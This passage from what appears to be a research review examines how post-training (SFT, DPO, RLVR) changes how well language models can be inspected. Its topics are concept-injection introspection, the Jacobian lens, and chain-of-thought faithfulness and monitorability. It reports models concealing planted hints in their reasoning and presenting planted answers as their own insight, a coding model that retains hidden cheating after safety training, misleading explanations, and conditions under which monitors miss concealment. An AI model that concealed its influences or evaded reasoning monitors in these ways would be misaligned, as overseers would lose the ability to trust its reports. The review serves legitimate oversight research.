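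### Preference training and contrasting answers

OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from each training stage, so Macar and colleagues could look for when the ability appears. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 points after DPO. The false-positive rate was high in the base and SFT models and fell to about zero with DPO.

They then trained the model themselves on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Except where the table names the base model, each run started from the SFT checkpoint:

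| Training | Detection minus false positives | Injections detected and named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another loss that compares two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with randomly shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
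| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The contrast between a better and a worse answer seems to matter most. Training on the better answers alone did not help, even with a KL penalty. A different loss that also compares answers worked as well as DPO, and SFT was not a necessary first step. The subject of the answer pairs made little difference. Leaving out any one subject, such as mathematics or safety, still gave at least +8.3 points, and every subject gave a positive result when used alone.

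Correct labels account for only part of the improvement, though, and some other effect of the training must account for the rest. Training on shuffled pairs, which teach no consistent preference, still raised the difference from −11.5 to +0.6, nearly half of the gain from ordinary DPO.

The negative values may also be partly due to how responses were scored. The judge, a language model, counted a claim of detection only if the response was coherent. Injection can make responses incoherent, so a model that says yes to almost everything could score lower on injected trials than on trials without injection. If so, DPO's advantage over SFT partly reflects SFT's high false-positive rate rather than better detection.

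Preference training did little to help the model name what was injected. After SFT on the preferred answers, the model correctly detected and named the injection in 4.6% of injected trials, compared with 3.5% for the official DPO checkpoint. The effect of DPO also depended on β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When β was 0.5 instead of 0.1, the difference was −0.3. In Gemma, the same kind of training raised the base model's difference from −2.7 to +4.6 at best, far below the official chat model's +38.2. Macar and colleagues did not establish why contrasting answers help, or what else in Gemma's post-training produced the rest of the chat model's difference.

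Post-training also hinders these reports. When learned refusal was removed from Gemma's chat model, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though its false positive rate also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

Ordinary answers may also understate the ability for other reasons. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve the chat model's reports and added it during the test. At the best layer, it raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 concepts outside its training data, with no false positives. They think the vector amplifies an existing ability, because the layers that respond best to injection stayed much the same. But they trained the vector on this task, so it could instead have added a new ability. Training such a vector on the base model would help separate the two explanations.

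### How the Gemma chat model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced detection with transcoders, sparse dictionaries similar to SAEs that reproduce what a block of neurons computes. They found two stages.

In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features become more active as the injection gets stronger. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal transitions. In later layers, a second group of features, called gates, pushes the answer towards "no". The gates are active by default, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

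As a simplified example, let e be the total evidence from the carriers, let the gate's activation be max(0, 5 − e), and let the model say yes when the gate is below 2. Without an injection, e is 0 and the gate is at 5, so the model says no. An injection that produces e = 4 lowers the gate to 1, and the model says yes. One that produces e = 2 lowers it only to 3, so the model says no even though its activations contain evidence of the injection. This is another case in which a model represents something that its answer doesn't report.

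Changing the features supported this account. Resetting the leading gates to their values in a run without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model claim a detection in up to 25.1% of cases. Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim of detection, it named the concept 57.7% of the time with the gates untouched and 46.2% after the reset.

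The circuit also helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". If they did, their opposites would point away from it. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between each pair's two vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered a detection. A single "yes" direction can't produce that result, although one direction did explain a substantial part of the variation between concepts.

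The leading gate responded much more weakly to injection in the base model than in the chat model. This may be because the dictionary fits the base model less well, since the researchers followed the same numbered feature in both models. But a test without a dictionary also found a difference between the models. Replacing the output of the neurons in layer 45 with its usual value cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2% in the chat model, while no layer stood out in the base model.

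### An injected thought or just something odd?

A circuit like this could be a general anomaly detector. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could detect injections by printing a warning whenever an activation vector grew too long, and few people would call that introspection.

The researchers tested the alarm explanation by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to report nothing. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B, whose circuit Macar and colleagues had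 traced, also failed this test.

All of these were chat models, so the result doesn't change the comparison with base models, but it does show that the ability post-training seems to have added is limited. An auditor could treat a "yes" as a reason to look for something unusual, but a "no" is weak evidence when the model misses most injections. The task is also artificial, because users don't normally add vectors to a model's activations. A model that succeeds at it may still be unable to report its goals or explain itself in a way that helps others predict its behaviour.

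### Reading what a model is ready to say

Researchers can also look for reportable content in the activations, without relying on the model's answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose. It improves on the logit lens. The logit lens uses the output layer unchanged, so it works poorly in earlier layers, which represent information in different coordinates from the last layer.

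The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ carries through to the last layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final activation at position t′ per unit change in each entry of the layer's activation at position t. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens then gives a score to every token:

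lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and U is the matrix that turns an activation into token scores. The activation generally makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring tokens, now or later.

For example, an activation might be (3, 1), where the first coordinate gives the score for "pain" and the second gives the score for "danger". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens scores "pain" 3 and "danger" 1. If the later layers, on average, double the second coordinate and then swap the two, the Jacobian lens converts (3, 1) to (2, 3) and ranks "danger" first.

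The Jacobian lens works on base models too. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies it and the logit lens to the base version of Gemma 3 4B, with a prompt that mentions "the animal that spins webs". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

### The Assistant's reactions during the user's message

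Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens in the same way to a finished Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and the pain is gone. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the finished model's top words partway through the message included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When it was 1,000 mg, they included "safe" and "safely". The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

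Three small sets of prompts, covering bereavement, hazards that the user mentions in passing, and requests to think of an answer without revealing it yet, showed the same pattern. The chat and base models wrote similar replies, and words for the expected reaction ranked near the top in both models during the reply. These words often ranked near the top in the chat model while it was still processing the user's message, but usually not in the base model.

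Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training can use the positions of the user's words to prepare the Assistant's response, because a chat model, unlike a base model, no longer has to predict those words. This means an auditor can read some of the Assistant's judgments before it has written anything.

The chat model's activations also contained comments on its own behaviour. When the researchers started its answer with an option it normally rejects, the word "BUT" became prominent in its activations, much more so than in the base model's. In 88% of these cases the chat model still argued for the option, so someone reading only the answer would have missed the conflict.

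In another test, the models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept still appeared in the lens for both models. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared, in 93% of the chat model's trials and 17% of the base model's, as did "damn", in 82% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a trace of self-monitoring, but the models may be responding to the instruction rather than to their failure to follow it.

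The lens can also reveal a tendency that later training has partly hidden. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then received RLHF safety training. It behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when working on code. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the lens at the start of its answers. The safety training had weakened this signal but not removed it, and a comparison model that was not trained to cheat showed almost none.

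### What the lens leaves out

The base-chat comparison may exaggerate how much post-training changed the model. The lens detects only what a model is ready to put into words, so the base model could represent the danger of an overdose in a form the lens misses. This is plausible because linear probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in base models almost as well as in chat models. Each set of prompts also had only seven to ten examples, and the researchers chose the reaction words for two of the sets by hand.

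The lens misses most of a concept's representation. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder, and the lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in the lens part of another item's vector, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore captures much of what the model can report but little else. It also misses many concepts that have no single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

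A lens fitted on a base model can fail badly on the chat model trained from it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to its later checkpoints as they worked through additions, and measured how highly the lens ranked the correct next token at 30 places just before a carried digit. With each checkpoint's own output layer, the token's median rank was 1,136 after SFT, 33,643 after DPO and 49,591 in the final model. With the base model's output layer, it was 2 or better for all three, so the information was still readable, but the lens did not match the new output layers. Just before the result of the addition, the median rank was 2 or better with either output layer, so an auditor who checked the lens only there would have missed the problem.

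## Does post-training make chain of thought less faithful?

Post-training has mixed effects on how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. In Olmo 3, DPO made the model's reasoning less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. Over the course of post-training, though, the model's explanations of ordinary decisions became more useful for predicting its behaviour. RLVR made stated reasoning easier to monitor in some experiments and less consistent with the answer in others. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different properties. Comparisons with base models are also weak, because base models often write no usable reasoning.

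### Three tests of stated reasoning

Nobody has a complete record of how a model reached an answer, so researchers can't check its reasoning directly. They use indirect tests instead.

One way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to delete its last steps or insert a mistake, then have the model answer from the altered text. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

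The hint test instead measures concealment, the share of followed hints that the reasoning never mentions.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed an observer, itself a language model, a question and another model's answer to it. The observer then predicted that model's answer to a similar question, once without its explanation and once with it. If the explanation gives a patient's age as the main reason for a diagnosis of heart disease, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. The resulting measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

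NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

When the models stated high confidence in their answers, the observers predicted correctly 67.4% of the time without the explanation and 79.4% with it. This gain of 12.0 points out of a possible 32.6 is a net reduction of about 37% in the observers' errors, or an NSG of 0.37. For answers with low stated confidence, accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 63.9%, an NSG of 0.11. The NSG is 0 if an explanation is useless and negative if it is misleading.

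A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it sees a planted answer, writes an argument for it, and then takes its final answer from that argument. Altering the argument changes the final answer, so the reasoning looks faithful, but a reader never learns about the planted answer. If a model writes out the steps for adding 20 and 30, deleting them doesn't change the answer, because the model can do the sum without them, but the steps aren't necessarily misleading. An explanation can also help predict a thousand ordinary loan decisions while omitting an influence that matters in only a few of them.

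### Early tests of whether answers depend on reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) disrupted the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF in several ways. Using eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured how often the model still gave its original answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning instead, the eight sets ranked in almost the same order.

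All the assistants that Lanham and colleagues tested had gone through RLHF. They suggested that base models might behave differently. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so a base model might stick more closely to the reasoning it has already written, including its mistakes. They did not test this.

Their results on model size also show why this kind of test can mislead. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without reasoning. Post-training could also lower this rate by improving a model's immediate answers, without making its reasoning more misleading.

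Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, compared base models with tuned ones. They paired each question with an altered version. For example, one question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and its altered version asks about Neptune. Each version came with its own reasoning, and swapping the parts gave two measures:

effect of the reasoning = accuracy(original question, original reasoning) − accuracy(original question, altered reasoning)

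effect of the question = accuracy(original question, original reasoning) − accuracy(altered question, original reasoning)

If a model follows its reasoning closely, the reasoning about Neptune will lead it to the wrong answer about Vulcan, so the effect of the reasoning will be large. The table gives both effects in percentage points for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

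| Model | StrategyQA, reasoning | StrategyQA, question | GSM8K, reasoning | GSM8K, question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 |

In Mistral, instruction tuning increased the effect of the reasoning by about 10 points on both sets. In Llama, the reasoning had much less effect in the RLHF model than in the base model, and almost none on mathematics. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning.

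That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The two pairs come from different developers, so many things besides the training method could explain the contrast between them. Two other RLHF models, Stable Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, depended heavily on their reasoning on GSM8K, with effects of 45.1 and 57.8 points.

Also, the models in this comparison were working from reasoning written by GPT-4, and they may treat their own differently. On StrategyQA, the effect for ChatGPT was 2.6 points when it used GPT-4's reasoning and 15.3 points when it used its own. A low score can also reflect competence. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered reasoning for mathematics problems, it often recognised that the reasoning was wrong and solved the problem correctly.

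In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about SFT. They kept the question fixed and changed either the reasoning or the surrounding instruction. Ideally, the answer would depend only on the reasoning.

GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to this ideal on GSM8K. Corrupting the numbers in its reasoning cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while adding a remark to the instruction that was misleading about the answer left accuracy at 74.6%. When the same model added six- and nine-digit numbers, corrupting the reasoning only lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.4%, but the misleading remark cut it to 22.8%, even though the reasoning stayed the same. On those sums, the model appears to have reached its answer in some other way and used the written steps to justify it.

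Bao and colleagues conclude that worked examples in the prompt make answers depend more on the reasoning, while SFT and RLHF make them depend on it less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the claim that SFT and DPO can weaken faithfulness. The citation is weak support for the claim about DPO, because the abstract by Bao and colleagues names RLHF instead. The survey also lists their work among studies that found larger models more faithful, but their abstract states that size alone does not help.

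The two studies' opposite conclusions about SFT may be less contradictory than they look. On StrategyQA, instruction tuning made Mistral's answers more sensitive to both the reasoning and the question itself. The question's effect rose from 17.9 to 31.9 points. Paul and colleagues emphasise the stronger effect of the reasoning, while Bao and colleagues count a similar direct influence, from the instruction to the answer, as a departure from the ideal. A model that became more sensitive to everything in its prompt could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

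### Planted hints at each stage of Olmo 3

Public checkpoints allow a more direct test of DPO. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) used planted hints to test four checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B: the base model, the SFT and DPO stages of its reasoning version (Think), and the final model after RLVR.

Each prompt included a block of metadata with a wrong answer in a tag. The block also described the question as complete and peer-reviewed, with a success rate of 73%. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Dhoot and colleagues used the 100 hardest that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time. They ran each question 20 times per checkpoint, and another language model judged whether the reasoning referred to the planted answer or relied on it.

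| Checkpoint | Followed the hint | Concealment among followed hints | Concealed cases that still name the metadata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 11% | 78% | – |
| SFT | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| DPO | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| RLVR | 10% | 51% | 76% |

The concealment rates account for how often the model would have chosen the same option without a hint. The model followed hints most often after SFT, but it also concealed the smallest share of them in its reasoning at that stage. DPO made the model follow fewer hints and conceal a larger share of those it followed. The small drop in concealment after RLVR was not statistically significant, so RLVR did not clearly undo the effect of DPO.

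Dhoot and colleagues warn against relying on the base model's figures. The base model has no chat template, and it gave a usable answer only about 55% of the time without worked examples. Three worked examples raised this to over 99%, but much of what counted as concealment was the model copying the planted letter with no reasoning, answering first and adding reasoning afterwards, or rambling for tens of thousands of characters and then guessing, rather than trying to hide anything. The apparent drop in concealment from 78% to 43% is therefore weak evidence that SFT made the model more honest. The claim that SFT created hint-following needs the same caution because it depends on the base model's 11% figure.

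The concealment rate rose after DPO mainly because the model openly followed fewer hints. In 1,000 attempts, the SFT model would follow about 190 hints and conceal 82 of them. The DPO model would follow 150 and conceal about 86, and the final model would follow 100 and conceal 51. Between SFT and DPO, openly followed hints fell from 108 to about 64, while concealed ones hardly changed. DPO may have taught the model to reject hints that it had discussed openly, which would raise the concealment rate without creating more concealed cases.

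The transcripts suggest a more active change. After SFT, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that it conflicted with the metadata, and wrote that it would give the planted answer anyway. After DPO, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer, then present the result as its own insight.

Tests without any written reasoning support the same conclusion. Compared with answering immediately, reasoning lowered the rate at which the model followed hints by 11 points after SFT and 13 points after RLVR, but raised it by 2 points after DPO. The 2-point increase may be noise, but reasoning clearly did less to stop the model from following hints after DPO than after SFT or RLVR.

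Many of the transcripts labeled "concealed" also mentioned the metadata without acknowledging the planted answer. After RLVR, for example, the reasoning often cited the 73% success rate. Among cases where the model followed the hint, the transcript was labeled concealed and never mentioned the metadata in roughly 22% after SFT, 25% after DPO and 12% after RLVR. These estimates multiply the concealment rate by the share of concealed transcripts that never mention the metadata. If any mention of the metadata counts as disclosure, RLVR more than reversed the effect of DPO. An auditor who reads the whole transcript could therefore learn more than from the judge's verdict alone, though a mention of the success rate doesn't reveal why the model chose its answer.

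DPO was also when a model in the same family began to detect concepts injected into its activations. Evidently, a model that can report such a change won't necessarily disclose a hint in its reasoning.

### Hints that take work to use

A hint that gives the answer in a tag is especially easy to conceal, because a model can copy the answer without reasoning. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that concealment is much harder when a model must calculate to use the hint, because it has to write the calculation down. They had tested only Gemini models, so Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven finished models from six families.

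Some of their hints gave the wrong answer as a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, starting from A = 0. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is option C.

Models followed simple hints and concealed it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option with no hint. GPT-5.5 did so most often. With the calculated hints, the rate fell close to the no-hint rate for most models. It remained 17 points higher for Qwen3.5-122B, but that model received a different kind of calculated hint from the others.

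Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Writing out the work improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on multiplication hints by at most 12 points, while GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56 points. Post-training could therefore make concealment easier if it enabled a model to do more calculations without writing them out.

So far, the models haven't used that ability much. Each model followed each type of calculated hint without mentioning it in at most 30% of attempts, even when it could have worked out the hint silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that post-training reinforces the habit of writing such work down, but they did not test base models with these hints. If they are right, post-training makes reasoning easier to inspect in this respect, though later training could remove the habit.

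### Explanations of ordinary decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations without planting hints. They used 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and the choices of self-driving cars. In the six datasets built from tables of real or realistic cases, paired questions differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For 18 finished models, explanations raised the accuracy of the five language models used as observers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%.

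They then measured NSG across the checkpoints of Olmo 3. NSG stayed flat or fell between the end of the main pretraining stage and the finished base model. It then generally rose during post-training at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, in the Think models and in the Instruct models, which don't produce extended reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter Think model reached 34.3% at its last checkpoint, after extra RLVR, close to the best scores of the finished models.

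The Instruct models were the one exception to the rise. They start from the Think models' SFT checkpoint and go through a second round of SFT on ordinary answers, which lowered NSG below the checkpoint's level. SFT can therefore raise or lower NSG, depending on the examples.

A model can have a higher NSG without describing its own decisions more accurately. Mayne and colleagues replaced finished models' explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of the models' own. In every family, the models' own explanations kept an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which may come from some access to how the model decided. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply, such as a sensible account of which symptoms matter.

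Mayne and colleagues made this comparison only for finished models. Olmo 3's post-training may have made its explanations more informative about the model itself, or it may have taught the model to write better explanations and make decisions that fit them.

NSG also depends on how consistent a model is, because no explanation can make a model fully predictable if it sometimes answers the same question differently. Even an observer who always predicted the most common answer would reach an NSG of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Post-training could raise NSG by making answers less random, and it can also help a model respond properly when asked for an explanation.

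Some explanations were also seriously misleading, which the averages don't show. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue towards four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers of deaths, it preferred not to intervene. An observer who believed this explanation would have predicted the same choice when the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

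### Why DPO can raise concealment while explanations improve

The two sets of Olmo 3 results are compatible because the studies tested different situations. Dhoot and colleagues planted a wrong answer and studied what the model wrote when it adopted that answer, while Mayne and colleagues gave the model ordinary cases. A model could learn to explain clearly how it weighs age and blood pressure and still fail to disclose that it copied an answer from a tag.

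Another difference is that Dhoot and colleagues examined the reasoning the model wrote before answering, while Mayne and colleagues mainly scored explanations in its response. For Qwen3 models, they compared the two directly, and the explanations had a higher NSG than the raw reasoning in every case. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, so the observers may have found the relevant points more easily in the shorter text. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with better explanations also has more revealing reasoning.

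The concealment rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Between SFT and the final model, the concealment rate rose from 43% to 51%, but by the earlier estimate, concealed cases fell from about 82 to 51 per 1,000 attempts because the model followed hints less often. The number of concealed cases is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how often hidden influence occurs. The concealment rate is more useful to someone who already suspects an influence and wants to know whether the reasoning would reveal it.

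### When RLVR makes reasoning easier to monitor

Standard RLVR rewards correct final answers, and often a required format, but not honest reasoning. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that reasoning models trained with RLVR tend to be more faithful than models trained without it. But the models in those comparisons also differ in many other ways, so following one model through RLVR gives better evidence about the effect of the training.

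Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, did this for Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both had already gone through SFT on long reasoning, so the results concern RLVR added to a tuned model. Rewards depended only on accuracy and format. A separate language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether a hint or other pressure in the prompt had influenced the answer. The score was

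monitorability = (share of influenced answers caught) · (share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none. Unlike the concealment rate, this score falls when the reasoning leads to false alarms.

Xiong and colleagues trained separate versions on different kinds of problem. The table gives the gains averaged over the two models:

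| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following problems, which ask for answers that meet stated constraints, produced the largest early gain. Training on them for 600 more steps after general training also raised the peak score, from 0.542 to 0.639 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 in the smaller model. Part of this improvement could come from the extra training rather than the type of problem. Science problems had mixed effects, and in Qwen3-4B they made its reasoning on code questions substantially harder to monitor.

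The early gains are probably somewhat overstated. Xiong and colleagues took the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be above the starting score even if nothing has changed. They then measured the later gain from that peak, which exaggerates how much progress slowed. This affects the differences between training sets less, since the gains were calculated the same way for all versions.

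Monitorability did not consistently improve with performance. In Qwen3-4B, for example, both rose on code but moved in opposite directions on mathematics. Harder tests reduced monitorability, and training on very hard problems barely improved it. Allowing longer reasoning during training could also limit the gain in monitorability, even when it made the model more accurate.

The reasoning also became easier to monitor, but it did not necessarily have more influence on the answer. The gains were associated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt during both reasoning and answering. Attention from the answer to the reasoning often fell. Attention is an imperfect measure of influence, but this pattern fits a model that mentions the hint more reliably because it reads the prompt more closely. Such a model would do better on a hint test but might do no better when researchers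 disturb its reasoning.

Early gains that level off or reverse may also help explain why RLVR didn't clearly reduce concealment in Olmo 3. Dhoot and colleagues tested only the model at the end of RLVR, so they could have missed a temporary improvement. The models, data and scores also differ between the studies, so this is only one possible explanation.

### When reasoning and answers drift apart

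RLVR can also make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers, as it did in a model that answers questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions. A response earned 0.1 for the correct format and 1 if the answer was also correct. As training continued, accuracy rose but consistency generally fell. In the worst cases, the reasoning supported one option and the model chose another.

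Zhao and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but they note that it doesn't show whether the reasoning matches the model's internal process. Agreement is a more basic requirement than that match. Anyone can spot a contradiction by reading the reasoning and the answer, but the two can fully agree even when the reasoning omits a hint the model used.

Some of their tests started the model's reasoning with a false statement, and contradicting that statement can help the model answer correctly. But agreement also fell on ordinary prompts. Adding misleading captions and false starts to the training data made the model more resistant to misleading captions, but did not stop the decline in agreement. Results varied widely between repeated training runs, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

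A simple explanation for the decline is that the reward doesn't penalize contradictory reasoning once a response has the right format and answer. Xiong and colleagues also rewarded only accuracy and format, but monitorability rose in most of their runs. The reasoning can evidently change in either direction under this kind of reward, depending on the starting model, the training problems and the test. Developers can partly constrain the reasoning by rewarding disclosure itself, as in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026).

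Faithfulness may also depend on whether a model needs its reasoning to earn the reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures two properties during RLVR: how much the reasoning influences the answer, and whether a separate checker can reach the same answer from the reasoning. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points, probably because the model could not do these tasks well without reasoning, so training had to make the reasoning useful. On tasks where the model was already accurate, the reward did little to encourage reliance on the reasoning. SFT on a small set of high-quality reasoning before RLVR substantially raised both properties, and they rose further during RLVR.

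In long addition, a model plausibly uses its written steps to reach the answer. Dalton read the activations of Olmo 3 7B on this task and also changed parts of its written reasoning. Suppressing the passages about carrying a digit affected the model's later answers, so the model was using them. The model's sensitivity to changes in meaningful passages also differed between training stages. Two checkpoints can therefore write similar steps but depend on them to different degrees, and an auditor can discover this only by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

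## Does preference training trade inspectability for output compliance?

Preference training doesn't seem to make activations harder to read in general, but it can make a model's written output less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. In the clearest case, DPO made models much more likely to misreport a document that contradicted their beliefs, often with no sign that they had changed anything. Models that show the same trained behaviour equally often can also differ greatly in how easily researchers find it in their activations. Compliance doesn't have to make models harder to inspect, though, because developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning, which is somewhat longer.

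### The argument for a trade

Raters judge only a model's output, and the loss is the same for any two internal computations that give the same answer probabilities, even if only one of them is easy to read. Preference training could therefore make a model harder to inspect without reducing its reward.

A model's internals can change without affecting its output. Suppose a model's activation is (3, 1), and the score for the answer "true" is its dot product with an output vector (2, 0), which is 6. Now rotate both vectors by a quarter turn. The activation becomes (−1, 3), the output vector becomes (0, 2), and the score is still 6. A probe built before the rotation to read the first coordinate now returns −1 instead of 3, but a new probe that reads the second coordinate returns 3. The old probe no longer transfers, but the information is still as easy to read with a new one.

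The model becomes truly less legible only if its encoding is more awkward. Suppose it represents true statements as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and false ones as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), each equally often. Both class means are (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe has no direction to use. A later layer can still recover the answer by multiplying the two numbers, so raters would not notice anything in the outputs.

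The argument goes further for written text, because raters may prefer less informative explanations. They could easily rate an explanation that reads like independent reasoning above one that reveals the model copied a hint.

### The argument against

Preference training starts from a base model that probes can already read, and its loss rewards neither keeping that encoding nor replacing it with one that is harder to read. Changing the encoding would require the layers that write the information and the layers that use it to change together, so small updates are more likely to reach a solution close to the base model. For example, DPO left most of Tülu 3's weights unchanged and GPT-2's toxic neurons almost intact.

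The KL penalty also keeps a model near its starting point, but it is averaged over prompts, so a large change on a few of them adds little to it. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave with probability 0.1, and that it is unchanged on the rest. The KL divergence on those 1% is ln 10, or about 2.3, but the average over all prompts is only 0.023.

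When a response contains reasoning followed by an answer, the penalty has two parts:

KL(whole response) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer, given the reasoning)

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains why the last term matters. If developers constrained only the overall mix of final answers, a model could keep that mix while changing which answers follow from the same reasoning. This would mislead a reader who relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. Neither term constrains the activations.

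If preference training trades inspectability for compliance, newly trained probes should do worse after it than before, and worse still with more preference training. If there is no trade, new probes should do about as well as before, and the damage should mostly affect old tools and the text that raters judge. Old tools could fail to transfer to the tuned model in either case, so that failure doesn't show whether there is a trade.

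The few tests on activations that isolate the preference stage mostly favour the second account. A probe for confident errors in Mistral-7B was about as accurate after ten passes of DPO as before, and a model in the Olmo 3 family began to detect injected concepts only after DPO. The evidence from text is less reassuring, because when Olmo 3 followed a hint, it concealed this in its reasoning more often after DPO.

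### Summaries that misreport their source

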